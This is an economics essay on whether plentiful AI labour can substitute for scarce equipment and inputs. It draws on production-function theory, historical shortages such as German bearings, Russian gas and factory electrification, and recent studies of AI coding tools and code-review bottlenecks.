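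Jones also ran a simulation that drops the first two assumptions. The techniques had a σ of 0.5, firms could combine two of them, and each of 1,000 rounds had about 500 techniques. Theory predicted a capital exponent of 0.333, and the simulated economies gave 0.325. This is good evidence that the shape of individual techniques hardly matters. But Jones chose the amount of capital per worker in each round from the range that the discovered techniques covered, so the simulation did not test values beyond that range, where a large increase in AI labour might take the economy.

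The evidence for Pareto distributions is mixed. Jones cites a study of German and American patents in which a Pareto distribution fits the most valuable patents well, but a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, fits the whole range better. He also relies on a theoretical result by Samuel Kortum. In a model where growth comes from drawing ideas at random, growth can stay steady only if the tail is Pareto, and with a thinner tail it fades to zero. Steady growth over the past century therefore supports the assumption for the economy as a whole. It is weaker evidence about any particular industry, and weaker still about techniques that use enormous amounts of thinking with very little equipment. Capital per worker has mostly risen during economic growth, so firms have had little reason to explore such techniques.

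### Does substitutability rise with capability?

In Jones's basic model, inventing more techniques raises output but leaves σ at 1. The model therefore does not support the argument that growth would be fast because σ would rise as AI became better at inventing techniques. In the example, an eightfold increase in N doubles output, since $8^{1/3}=2$, but a thousandfold increase in labour still multiplies output by 100, from a higher starting point. If the menu of techniques ends at a tenfold ratio, the gain stays at 7.4 even with more research of this kind.

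León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, give a formula for menus of any smooth shape. If σ is the elasticity within a technique, the elasticity after firms have changed technique is

$$\sigma_{LR}=\sigma+\frac{(1-\sigma)^2}{1-\sigma-c}$$

The number c describes how the menu curves on a graph with logarithmic axes. Jones's menu is a straight line on such a graph, so c is zero and $\sigma_{LR}$ is exactly 1. If the menu bows outward, c is negative and $\sigma_{LR}$ is below 1, while an inward bow makes c positive and $\sigma_{LR}$ above 1. The formula holds only when c is below 1 − σ. If σ = 0.3, for example, $\sigma_{LR}$ is 0.59 when c = −1 and 1.5 when c = 0.3.

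Progress that improves a and b in the same proportion moves the menu outward without changing its curvature. To raise σ, AI would have to improve the specialised techniques at the two ends of the menu more than the balanced ones in the middle. This could happen, since researchers with abundant labour and scarce equipment would have good reason to work on one of the ends. But these models don't imply that greater capability must have this effect.

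AI has a better chance of changing how far the menu extends. In the random version of Jones's model, the menu has an end, though the Cobb-Douglas formula does not show it. After any finite number of projects, one technique has the highest b, and with Leontief techniques output cannot exceed that b times K, however much labour is used. This ceiling rises with research roughly in proportion to $N^{1/\kappa_K}$. With $\kappa_K=2.5$, as in Jones's simulations, doubling research raises the ceiling by about 32% but raises output at ordinary input levels by only about 10%. Raising the ceiling tenfold takes about 316 times as much research.

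That last figure is very sensitive to κ. Jones says that studies of patent values and scientific productivity typically find exponents between 0.5 and 1.5. At those values, a tenfold higher ceiling would take only about 3 to 32 times as much research. He chose higher values because lower ones would mean implausibly large jumps in economy-wide productivity. At κ = 2, a typical new record would beat the old one by 40%.

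In Jones's model, the claim about capability is therefore wrong about the elasticity along the menu, but right about how much labour can increase before that elasticity collapses. The speed of the search also matters. If labour rises a thousandfold in a few years while the menu extends only to a tenfold ratio, output stays at 7.4 times its old level until researchers find better techniques. N counts completed research projects, which may need equipment and experiments as well as thought. If they do, the shortage of the scarce input also slows the search for techniques that use less of it.

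### Where the result fails

The Cobb-Douglas result holds only if people keep finding very good techniques. *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change* (Growiec 2013) argues that these will be rarer than Jones assumes, because modern techniques consist of many parts that all have to work. A technique is then only as good as its worst part. Growiec's example, taken from the economist Michael Kremer, is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart because an inexpensive rubber seal failed.

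When techniques have many parts, their overall quality follows a Weibull distribution, whose tail is thinner than a Pareto tail. For several common distributions of the parts, the menu becomes a straight line on ordinary axes, so each extra unit of b requires giving up the same amount of a. Since a cannot fall below zero, b has a maximum, which is three times its original value when capital's share is one third.

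Choosing among techniques still helps in this case, but much less. The long-run σ lies between 0.5 and 1, and is 0.59 when each technique has a σ of 0.3. A thousandfold increase in labour then multiplies output by 4.7, compared with 1.6 with one technique and 100 with Jones's menu.

Growiec also considers the opposite case, in which ideas are simple and researchers can try repeatedly and keep only the best result, which puts σ above 1. He finds this much less realistic, because technology is becoming more complex and most estimates of σ are below 1. Both reasons are fair, but they are based on a world where researchers' time was expensive. Cheap AI labour would make repeated attempts much easier wherever an attempt takes little except thinking, as in software or mathematics. It would help less with a jet engine, where each attempt has to be built and tested and a single weak part can still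 ruin the whole design.

The result also fails when every technique needs some minimum amount of the scarce input. If flour is the scarce input, for example, b has a firm upper limit because no method of baking makes a standard loaf from a tenth of the usual flour. More research can bring firms closer to that limit but cannot raise it. The menu that ended at a tenfold ratio was a case of this kind, with b limited to 4.6 times its original value.

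A less obvious weakness is the assumption that a and b are independent. Growiec observes in his 2006 paper that Jones gives no reason for it, and that nobody has evidence on how the two are related. The published version of Growiec's *A New Class of Production Functions* drops the assumption. If techniques that use labour well also tend to use capital well, a few all-round techniques are the best choice for most input mixes. Switching techniques then adds less substitutability, and σ is below 1. If techniques that are good with one input tend to be bad with the other, firms have a wide choice of specialised techniques and σ is above 1.

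For Leontief techniques whose two Pareto exponents both equal κ, the result is

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{1+\kappa\delta}$$

where δ measures the dependence and is zero when the draws are independent. With κ = 5, a δ of 0.2 gives σ = 0.5 and a δ of −0.1 gives σ = 2. The second value looks like good news for those who expect AI to get around bottlenecks, but it has a cost. Under negative dependence the menu can move outward only so far, because beyond some point every improvement for one input makes the technique worse for the other. Substitution is easy in such an economy, but technical progress eventually stops.

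### A high elasticity can fall

In these models, the choice among techniques makes an economy more flexible than any of its parts. An economy can also start out very flexible and become less so as one input becomes abundant.

A studio can make two kinds of film. An animated film needs nine units of cognitive labour and one unit of studio time, while a live-action film needs one unit of cognitive labour and nine of studio time. Neither kind of film allows substitution between the two inputs, but audiences like both kinds equally. With ten units of each input, the studio makes one film of each kind.

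As cognitive labour becomes cheaper, the studio buys more of it and shifts towards animation. With 20 units it can make the equivalent of three films, and with 50 units, six. Fractions of a film stand for films still in progress. Every ten units add one film, so labour seems to be a perfect substitute for studio time. At 90 units the studio makes ten animated films and no live-action ones. Each of those ten still needs a unit of studio time, so further labour adds no films. After a thousandfold increase in labour, to 10,000 units, the studio would still make ten films, though extrapolating from the early results would predict 1,001.

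The aggregate σ is a weighted average of several elasticities, here the audience's willingness to switch between films and the studio's ability to substitute between inputs within each film. The weights change as labour becomes abundant. The labour-heavy product comes to dominate, and the small amount of scarce input it needs, which hardly mattered before, becomes the bottleneck.

Estimates of σ from small changes can therefore be too low or too high. They will be too low for the long run if firms have not had time to change technique, and too high for a much larger change if the activities that switched were the easiest ones to switch. Data from the move to remote work during the Covid-19 pandemic would give an overestimate, because the jobs that went online were mostly the ones that could easily do so, and their success is little evidence about nursing or construction.

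For a thousandfold change, it is more useful to know how much output the best feasible technique could get from a unit of the scarce input than to know the value of σ. In the film example, that maximum is one film per unit of studio time, so anyone who knew the animation recipe could have calculated the ceiling of ten films before any workers were added.

### How long the long run is

Jones (2003) gave an early version of the theory in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*. He wanted to explain why American growth had been so steady even though most measured values of σ were below 1 and capital's share of income varied. He proposed that σ is low in the short run, while firms use their existing technique, and equals 1 in the long run, after they have found techniques suited to their new mix of inputs.

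Jones shows that capital's share of income changes over time, even in the United States, which would not happen if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were always 1. The national share rose only from 31% in 1960 to 34% in 1996, but over the same period capital's share fell from 41% to 22% in motor vehicles and rose from 25% to 42% in agriculture. In 22 of 35 industries, it had a significant trend of at least a tenth of a percentage point a year.

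These trends lasted for more than three decades, so if the long-run σ is 1 in every industry, it seems to take a very long time to reach that value. But shares can also move for reasons unrelated to technique, such as changes in workers' bargaining power, and Jones says he would be just as happy with that explanation.

León-Ledesma and Satchi model the delay by assuming that a firm loses some output when it changes technique, so firms move to a better technique gradually. They set the long-run σ at 1, citing the rough stability of labour's share in the United States since 1929 and in Britain since 1921. That stability fits their model, but it also fits Aghion and colleagues' explanation, Baumol's cost disease.

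Existing equipment is one source of delay that better ideas do not remove. Jones mentions models in which a firm can choose any ratio of labour to capital when it orders a machine but cannot change the ratio afterwards. The economy then adapts only as fast as it replaces its machines. If a tenth of the remaining old machines wear out each year and firms replace only those, about half are still running after six and a half years, even if AI designs a perfect replacement on the first day. Firms could scrap the old machines sooner, but they would then have to build more new machines, which are the scarce input.

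## How fast production was redesigned in past shortages and technology changes

Old equipment delays switching to a better technique, but we cannot tell from models alone how long. We have actual times from four episodes. German industry lost much of its supply of ball bearings in 1943 and of Russian gas in 2022, carmakers ran short of computer chips in 2021, and American manufacturers took about forty years to learn how to use the electric motor.

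### German ball bearings and synthetic fuel

Bearings let the moving parts of engines, vehicles and aircraft turn with little friction. Allied planners judged that German war production could not do without them, and plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. In August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the town. According to the American Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the industry's records and questioned its officials, the Schweinfurt plants' output in September was 35% of its previous level. If output elsewhere did not change, national output fell by about a third.

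The bombers returned in October, but German fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroyed 62 of the 228 planes, and the Americans stayed away for the next four months. In that time the German government put one official in charge of bearings, with unlimited priority for men and materials. Manufacturers dispersed production, repaired what they could and drew on large stocks. Repairs were easier than the view from the air suggested, because machine tools had survived far better than buildings. Engineers also redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings wherever possible. Output recovered to its old level by autumn 1944, about a year after the first raid, and the Survey found that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production.

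The economist Mancur Olson treated the episode as evidence that almost anything can be replaced. According to his analysis, as retold in the column *Free exchange*, manufacturers who had insisted on ball bearings found that simple bearings were often good enough. Stocks covered the remaining uses while the Germans built replacement plants and, eventually, redesigned many military supplies to work without ball bearings.

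Redesign was only part of the recovery, and the Survey does not estimate how large a part. Germany could also import bearings. Time reported during the war that Americans were pressing the Swedish manufacturer SKF to stop supplying them, but Sweden agreed to a large reduction only in June 1944 (*Swedish Ball-Bearings*, Otago Daily Times, 1944). The recovery also took workers and materials from other uses. The economic historians Harrison and Voth say that both Britain and Germany shifted the burden of economic warfare onto civilians, and that German war production began to decline once civilians would not give up any more.

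In May 1944 the Allies began a sustained attack on Germany's synthetic fuel plants, and the same methods failed. The government again appointed a single official with overriding priority, who used as many as 350,000 men. Output still fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September. The plants were too large and complex to disperse easily. The largest, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, but the bombers kept coming back, and it averaged 9% of capacity from then until the end of the war. Germany's fuel stocks were practically gone within six months.

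The fuel plants also supplied most of Germany's nitrogen, which goes into both fertiliser and explosives. Planners first took nitrogen from farms, which had been getting 54% of the supply. When little was left to take, munitions makers redesigned their shells to use a mixture of explosive and rock salt, which made the shells worse.

Germany's aircraft industry recovered from heavy bombing, and monthly fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944. By then, fuel and trained pilots had become the bottleneck. Synthetic plants produced 5,000 tons of aviation fuel that month, down from 175,000 in April. The US Strategic Bombing Survey could not establish what happened to all the fighters, but only a minority appeared in combat.

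### Russian gas in 2022

Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and gas met more than a quarter of Germany's energy needs. On 7 March a group of economists including Rüdiger Bachmann, Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick published a forecast that Germany would lose 1 to 3% of its output in the first year if the supply stopped. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that this could cause the worst crisis since the Second World War, and studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

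Russia cut gas deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reviews what followed. Two of the three authors are judging their own forecast, but the main figures come from official statistics. German output grew by almost 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. This rules out the most alarming predictions, because a 12% loss would imply that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%. It does not prove that the loss was between 1 and 3%, because nobody can observe how the economy would have done with Russian gas.

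The disagreement was largely about whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else, was zero or very low. If σ is zero, 20% less gas means 20% less output, however little the country spends on gas. Moll and colleagues show that a σ of 0.05 reduces the loss to 2.7%, because gas accounts for 1% of total spending. The table extends their example to smaller and larger cuts.

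| Fall in gas supply | Loss of output if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.05 | If σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% | 7.3% |

A little substitutability therefore helps a lot in a moderate shortage but much less in a severe one. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its earlier consumption, a loss that belongs near the bottom of the table. It avoided a severe shortage mainly by importing more gas from Norway, the United States and other countries, which replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Users also cut their consumption by about 20%, and part of what they saved went into storage.

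Moll and colleagues also use a formula that does not require anyone to know σ. If s is the share of national spending that goes to imported gas and m is the amount of gas imported, the loss is roughly

$$\Delta\log Y\approx s\,\Delta\log m+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta s\,\Delta\log m$$

When an input is hard to replace, its price rises sharply as it becomes scarce, and so does its share of spending, s. The original forecast included a case in which imports fell by 30% and s rose from 1.2% to 4.8%, which gives a loss of about 1%. The share actually rose from around 1% to around 4%. A rising share of spending could also help identify bottlenecks in an economy with plentiful AI, since spending would concentrate on whatever AI could not replace.

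German households and small businesses used 17% less gas, mostly for heating, and industry used 26% less. Some firms changed technique, including one that switched a glass-melting furnace from gas to fuel oil. Others bought goods that take a lot of gas to make instead of making them. BASF cut ammonia production at its main German site and imported ammonia, partly from its own plants abroad. This worked well for Germany, but making the ammonia still took gas elsewhere, so imports could not have solved a worldwide gas shortage.

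Some production stopped, and output in energy-intensive industries, which make up about a sixth of German industrial production, fell by close to 20%. Output in the rest of industry declined only slightly, and the feared chain reaction did not occur.

Prices coordinated much of the response. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, the economist Tarek Hassan (2023) agrees that events confirmed the forecast but stresses that such models assume people still face the full price. Germany paid households a lump sum based on 80% of their past consumption and left the price of each additional unit unchanged. If the price was 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and the government's reference price was 12, a household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year received €1,040 and still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it did not use. Capping the price at 12 cents would have cut that saving by about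 half.

Luck explains little of the outcome. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13% of the fall in gas use in 2022 to mild weather, and a drought and problems at French nuclear plants made it harder to save gas in power stations. They also calculate that if Russian deliveries had ended on 1 April, German gas stores would still have been a quarter full at the end of the winter, instead of about 65% full. This assumes that the other imports would have arrived on the same schedule.

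### Electric motors in factories

Electrification began with a new opportunity instead of a shortage, and it is the slowest of the four cases. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes nineteenth-century factories in which one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if most machines were idle, and a breakdown could stop a whole factory.

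Manufacturers started to use electric motors in about 1883, and the technique went through three stages:

- In line-shaft drive, an electric motor replaced the steam engine and everything else stayed the same. At one Connecticut mill a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.
- Group drive, which spread from the 1890s, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Factories could organise work in separate departments and switch off those they were not using.
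- Unit drive put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

Unit drive, which gave each machine its own electric motor, let factories redesign production. Workers no longer had to oil shafts or tighten belts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which reduced carrying, and cranes could travel through the space the belts had filled. Energy was a minor consideration because fuel or electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. The larger gain was in output. Engineers reported in 1901 that output was often 20 to 30% higher with the same floor space, machines and workers.

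Those gains took decades to appear in national figures. The table shows Devine's figures for electric motors' share of the power used to drive machines, alongside two indexes of manufacturing productivity (1879 = 100).

| Year | Share of electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
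| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power used in manufacturing, yet output per hour had grown by only 12% in ten years. It rose by 72% in the following decade, when unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common method. Other changes in manufacturing also contributed to the increase. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) links about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors, based on a comparison of industries.

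Lack of imagination explains some of the delay. Until the 1890s most manufacturers saw electricity as a convenient way to bring power to the factory, and kept the shafts inside the building. But an engineer proposed group drive in print in 1891, and by 1904 most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools. Factories took another two decades to adopt it widely.

Devine gives several reasons why factories were slow to adopt unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, so unit drive could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which several machines shared a motor. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and were slow to redesign them around motors. Most factories with motors still generated their own electricity in 1909, and cheap power from utilities became widely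 available only in the following decade. Above all, few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. David also emphasised that it did not pay to replace serviceable factories built for the old system. New plants could adopt unit drive from the start, while some old ones kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

### Car chips in 2021

Modern cars contain many small chips, which control parts from the engine to the windows. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and chipmakers sold the capacity to other customers. Demand for cars then recovered faster than expected. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the resulting chip shortage would cut that year's production by 7.7 million vehicles, a little under a tenth of normal output, and cost the industry $210 billion in revenue.

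Most carmakers closed assembly lines for a time, gave their chips to the most profitable models, or left out features such as heated seats. Tesla switched some of its control units to chips it could still buy and rewrote the software to run on them, which it said took only weeks. It delivered about 936,000 cars in 2021, 87% more than the year before. Much of that growth came from its expanding factory in Shanghai, so the new software accounts for far less than the full increase.

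Tesla had an advantage because it wrote much of its own software, while many competitors bought complete control units from suppliers and could not change them without the supplier's help. But Tesla's new software only moved demand from scarce chips to less scarce ones. Expanding capacity for the scarce types required new chip factories, which usually take at least two years to build.

### Statistical estimates over short and long periods

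Case studies can't provide an average, so economists also estimate σ from large data sets. Most of these estimates are for capital and labour. They are more relevant than the case studies to whether plentiful cognitive labour could make up for scarce equipment, though they do not apply directly to gas or bearings.

Estimates of the substitution elasticity, σ, depend on which price differences are used. Year-to-year changes capture only the short run and tend to give low values. To measure the long run, *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model* (Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick, 2017) uses only movements that take eight years or more in data on American industries. It finds a σ of about 0.4. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, 2021) compares factories in parts of the United States with different wages. These differences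 last for many years, so firms have had time to adapt. The paper estimates a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole. This is higher than its estimate for a single factory because customers can also shift their spending between factories that use different amounts of labour.

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. But journals tend to publish some results more readily than others, and comparisons between countries also seem to push the estimates up. After correcting for these and other problems, the researchers estimated the elasticity at 0.3.

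All three results are below the long-run value of 1 that Jones proposed, even where firms had years to adapt. In the earlier example with capital's share at one third, unlimited labour multiplied output by only about 1.6 at σ = 0.3. The same formula gives 2.1 at σ = 0.4 and 13 at σ = 0.7. This range is wide, and the data behind it come from modest price differences, which are a poor guide to a thousandfold change. Wages in an expensive American city may be 50% higher than in a cheap one, but wages have never differed a thousandfold between cities using the same technology.

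The wartime and gas shortages also changed the ratio of inputs far less than a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour with fixed equipment would. When Germany lost a third of its bearings, it had about 1.5 times as much of everything else per bearing. A 20% cut in gas raises the amount of other inputs per unit of gas by a quarter. However, the increase in cognitive labour would add to one input without cutting another, leaving existing production intact.

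### What made some workarounds fast

Most of the quick adjustments used known alternatives. The plain bearing already existed when German engineers turned to it in 1943, and gas users already had fuel oil and foreign ammonia. These cases show how fast producers can switch to a known technique, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast people, or AI, can invent a new one.

Spare stocks gave the Germans more time in the Schweinfurt case, and imports did so in both German shortages, but neither removed the need for the scarce input. With fuel, the Germans had little in reserve, lost Romania's oil fields in August 1944, and had no other material that could power a tank.

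Urgency helped but was clearly not enough. Germany needed aviation fuel at least as badly as bearings, and it gave both industries a chief with extraordinary powers. Those powers worked better where production used many separate machines that workers could move. In 2022 nobody directed the adjustment, and millions of users responded to prices and public appeals. Under each of these arrangements, the people who saw an alternative could also adopt it. A carmaker that needed its supplier's permission to alter a control unit had less freedom to do this, as did a factory manager in 1910 whose employer would not write off the old shafts.

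Successful workarounds are easier to remember than failed ones. Moll and colleagues collected 36 examples of German firms and households replacing gas, but a list of successes doesn't show how often attempts failed. Their national figures are better evidence because they include the chemical plants that cut production. The Allied bombing campaign is a fairer sample because planners chose the targets before they knew which industries would recover. Bearing and aircraft production recovered within about a year. Synthetic fuel production did not, though repeated bombing made that a harsher test than an ordinary shortage.

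During the oil shocks of the 1970s, spending on oil rose from about 1.5% to 7% of world output, and the American economy shrank by 2.5% after the first shock. Moll and colleagues suggest that these shocks were more costly than the loss of Russian gas partly because oil was a larger part of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.05, a 20% cut in an input reduces output by 2.7% if the input's share is 1%, and by about 4.5% if its share is 2%.

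### Thinking time and building time

AI could shorten the delays that came from working out what to do. The following division is approximate, because people often learned what to do by building something and seeing how it performed.

| Case | Mostly thinking | Mostly building, moving or installing |
|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | Finding equipment that could use other bearings and planning new sites | Repairing and dispersing plants, about a year |
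| Russian gas | Choosing other fuels and suppliers | First German terminal for liquefied gas, about ten months; replacing boilers, years |
| Electric motors | From the first motors to wide agreement on unit drive, about 20 years | New machine tools, power stations and factories, another 20 years or so |
| Car chips | Rewriting and testing software, weeks at Tesla | New chip factories, two years or more |

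Faster thinking could have saved the most time in electrification. An AI system that understood factories well might have proposed unit drive as soon as suitable motors existed, and designed the machine tools to go with it. That could have removed much of the first 20 years, though inventors also had to develop better motors, and the early plants provided knowledge nobody had in 1883. Most of the second 20 years would have remained unless AI also made new factories so much better or cheaper that owners chose to scrap the old ones early.

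In the German shortages, better ideas could have saved much less time. The economists who forecast the effects of losing Russian gas wrote their paper in ten days. Germany began planning its own import terminals immediately after the invasion, but the first didn't open until 17 December 2022, and German terminals supplied only about 3% of normal consumption that winter. Faster planning might have saved a few weeks, but saving more would have required faster construction or an alternative that needed no construction.

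Tesla's software is the one clear case in which developing the new technique was almost entirely mental work. The company could install the software on equipment it was already making, so weeks of work led quickly to finished cars. AI could greatly speed up this kind of redesign, including the testing that engineers can do on a computer. It would do less for a change like unit drive, which requires building a different factory after the design is finished.

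## What happens inside firms when AI speeds up one step of the work

Software companies are the clearest current test of whether redesigning work removes a bottleneck, moves it to another step or leaves it in place. AI has already made writing code much faster, and these companies can change how they work without building a new factory.

A developer saves each small set of changes as a commit. When a feature or repair is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the code before it joins the main version. The team periodically packages the result as a release, a numbered version that people can install. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, pull requests should pile up awaiting review.

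### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so conditions were unusually favourable. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

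Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but reached it in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

It is less clear how much of this increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better AI models may explain it, but the data cannot show this.

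Reviewers could not keep up. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company then changed its review process. It expanded AI review from 19% of pull requests to 84% and began to approve some automatically. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%.

The company reduced overall waiting times by sending fewer pull requests through the slow step, commented human review, rather than by speeding that step up. Before the change, nine out of ten pull requests with these reviews were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

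Whether this redesign succeeded depends on the quality of the code. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain, and security flaws that nobody has found yet. If human reviewers mainly caught such problems, the company relieved its bottleneck partly by accepting lower-quality code.

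### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more of the work, through to release. The researchers used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

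Some developers used three kinds of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that write code under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. Their commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

Autocomplete gives the cleanest test of a bottleneck because it helps only with writing code. In the model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort in a CES formula. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by the factor

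$$\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage produces 1% more. The best fit is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. The table starts from the measured increase in lines of code and applies the formula five times. The last column repeats the calculation for unlimited code.

| Stage | Measured increase with autocomplete | Increase in the model | Increase with unlimited code |
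|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting value) | unlimited |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

By this estimate, autocomplete had already delivered almost everything that faster code writing could achieve. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the model allows for unlimited code, so they probably helped with later steps too, such as preparing commits and pull requests. The bottleneck receded because AI moved into the next stages. That is mostly automation, since the list of stages stayed the same. (The effect on releases also varied widely, from 29% among Claude Code users to almost nothing among users of OpenAI's Codex.)

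The σ of 0.25 is a rough estimate from fitting two parameters to five numbers. It assumes that developers did not move any of the time they saved to later stages. If they did, the true σ is probably lower.

Customers may also be a bottleneck. The monthly number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to find and try them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang cannot tell which. If customers' time is the limit, changing how developers work will not remove it.

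### Why one study finds a doubling and the other 30%

The studies disagree much less than these figures suggest. Both count pull requests, and the GitHub study finds the larger effect, with developers who used every tool producing 2.5 times as many. That gain shrinks to 30% in the stages after the pull request. He and colleagues did not measure those stages, so the company's doubling in pull requests does not show that its customers received twice as much useful software.

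Releases are also an imperfect measure. A release with twice as many features still counts as one, so a 30% increase may understate how much more software developers shipped. The GitHub figures also average each developer's percentage change, so occasional programmers, who gained most, count as much as very active ones.

The company's managers could change the process by introducing AI review for everyone, while a developer who contributes to someone else's public project usually has to wait for its maintainers. Within the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. New factories had a similar advantage over old ones when electric motors arrived. The newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

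### Chains of tasks

A firm can also combine stages. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the result. They call it an AI chain when AI does several steps in a row and the worker checks only the final result. An AI chain involves some redesign in the strict sense, because it removes the checks between steps.

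Chaining can make AI worthwhile even when using it for any single step would waste time. Suppose each of three steps takes a person 20 minutes. Having AI do one step and checking the result takes 18 minutes, and AI succeeds 80% of the time. The worker has to repeat failed attempts, so the expected time is 18/0.8, or 22.5 minutes, which is longer than doing the step by hand.

In a chain, the worker asks once and checks once. If the final result is as easy to check as a single step, an attempt still takes 18 minutes. All three steps succeed in about 51% of attempts, so the expected time is

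$$\frac{18}{0.8^3}\approx 35\text{ minutes}$$

instead of 60. With a success rate of 60% per step, the chain would take 83 minutes and nobody should use it. It breaks even at about 67% and takes only 25 minutes at 90%. An improvement in AI from 60% to 66% would therefore change nothing, while a slightly larger one would move all three steps to AI at once.

The order of the steps matters too. If AI can do the first and last steps but not the middle one, a worker has to check its output twice instead of once. A firm may even benefit from letting AI do a step that people do better, if bringing in a person would cost more than AI's occasional failures.

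Handing work from one employee to another also takes time. Firms accept this because it lets them hire specialists and avoid paying highly skilled people to do simple work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes job design as a balance between the gains from specialisation and the costs of coordination. If AI takes over steps that used to belong to several specialists, the firm can give the whole chain to one person and eliminate the handovers between them. Reorganising jobs in this way takes longer than adopting AI within existing ones, because the firm has to change job descriptions and workers may need new skills.

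The 2025 paper tests the theory using lists of tasks in different occupations and data on how people use Anthropic's AI. Tasks that AI performs tend to sit next to each other, and occupations use AI less when the tasks suited to it are scattered. When similar tasks appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to do them where it already does the neighbouring tasks. These results fit the theory, but a GPT model supplied the order of the tasks, and AI may do neighbouring tasks because they resemble each other. Comparing similar tasks across occupations reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it.

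### What people do with the time they save

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study a related effect they call O-ring automation, after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, the quality of a product depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can concentrate on the remaining tasks and do them better.

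For example, a worker might divide the day equally among four tasks, with the quality of each proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task at its old quality, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. Multiplied together, these three gains raise the quality of the product by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. In practice extra time usually brings diminishing returns, so the gain would be smaller.

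Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied do not seem to have spent the time they saved on code review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments doubled. Developers instead opened more pull requests, which the company had asked for and measured. Automation can free time for a bottleneck task, but managers also have to give people a reason to spend it on that task.

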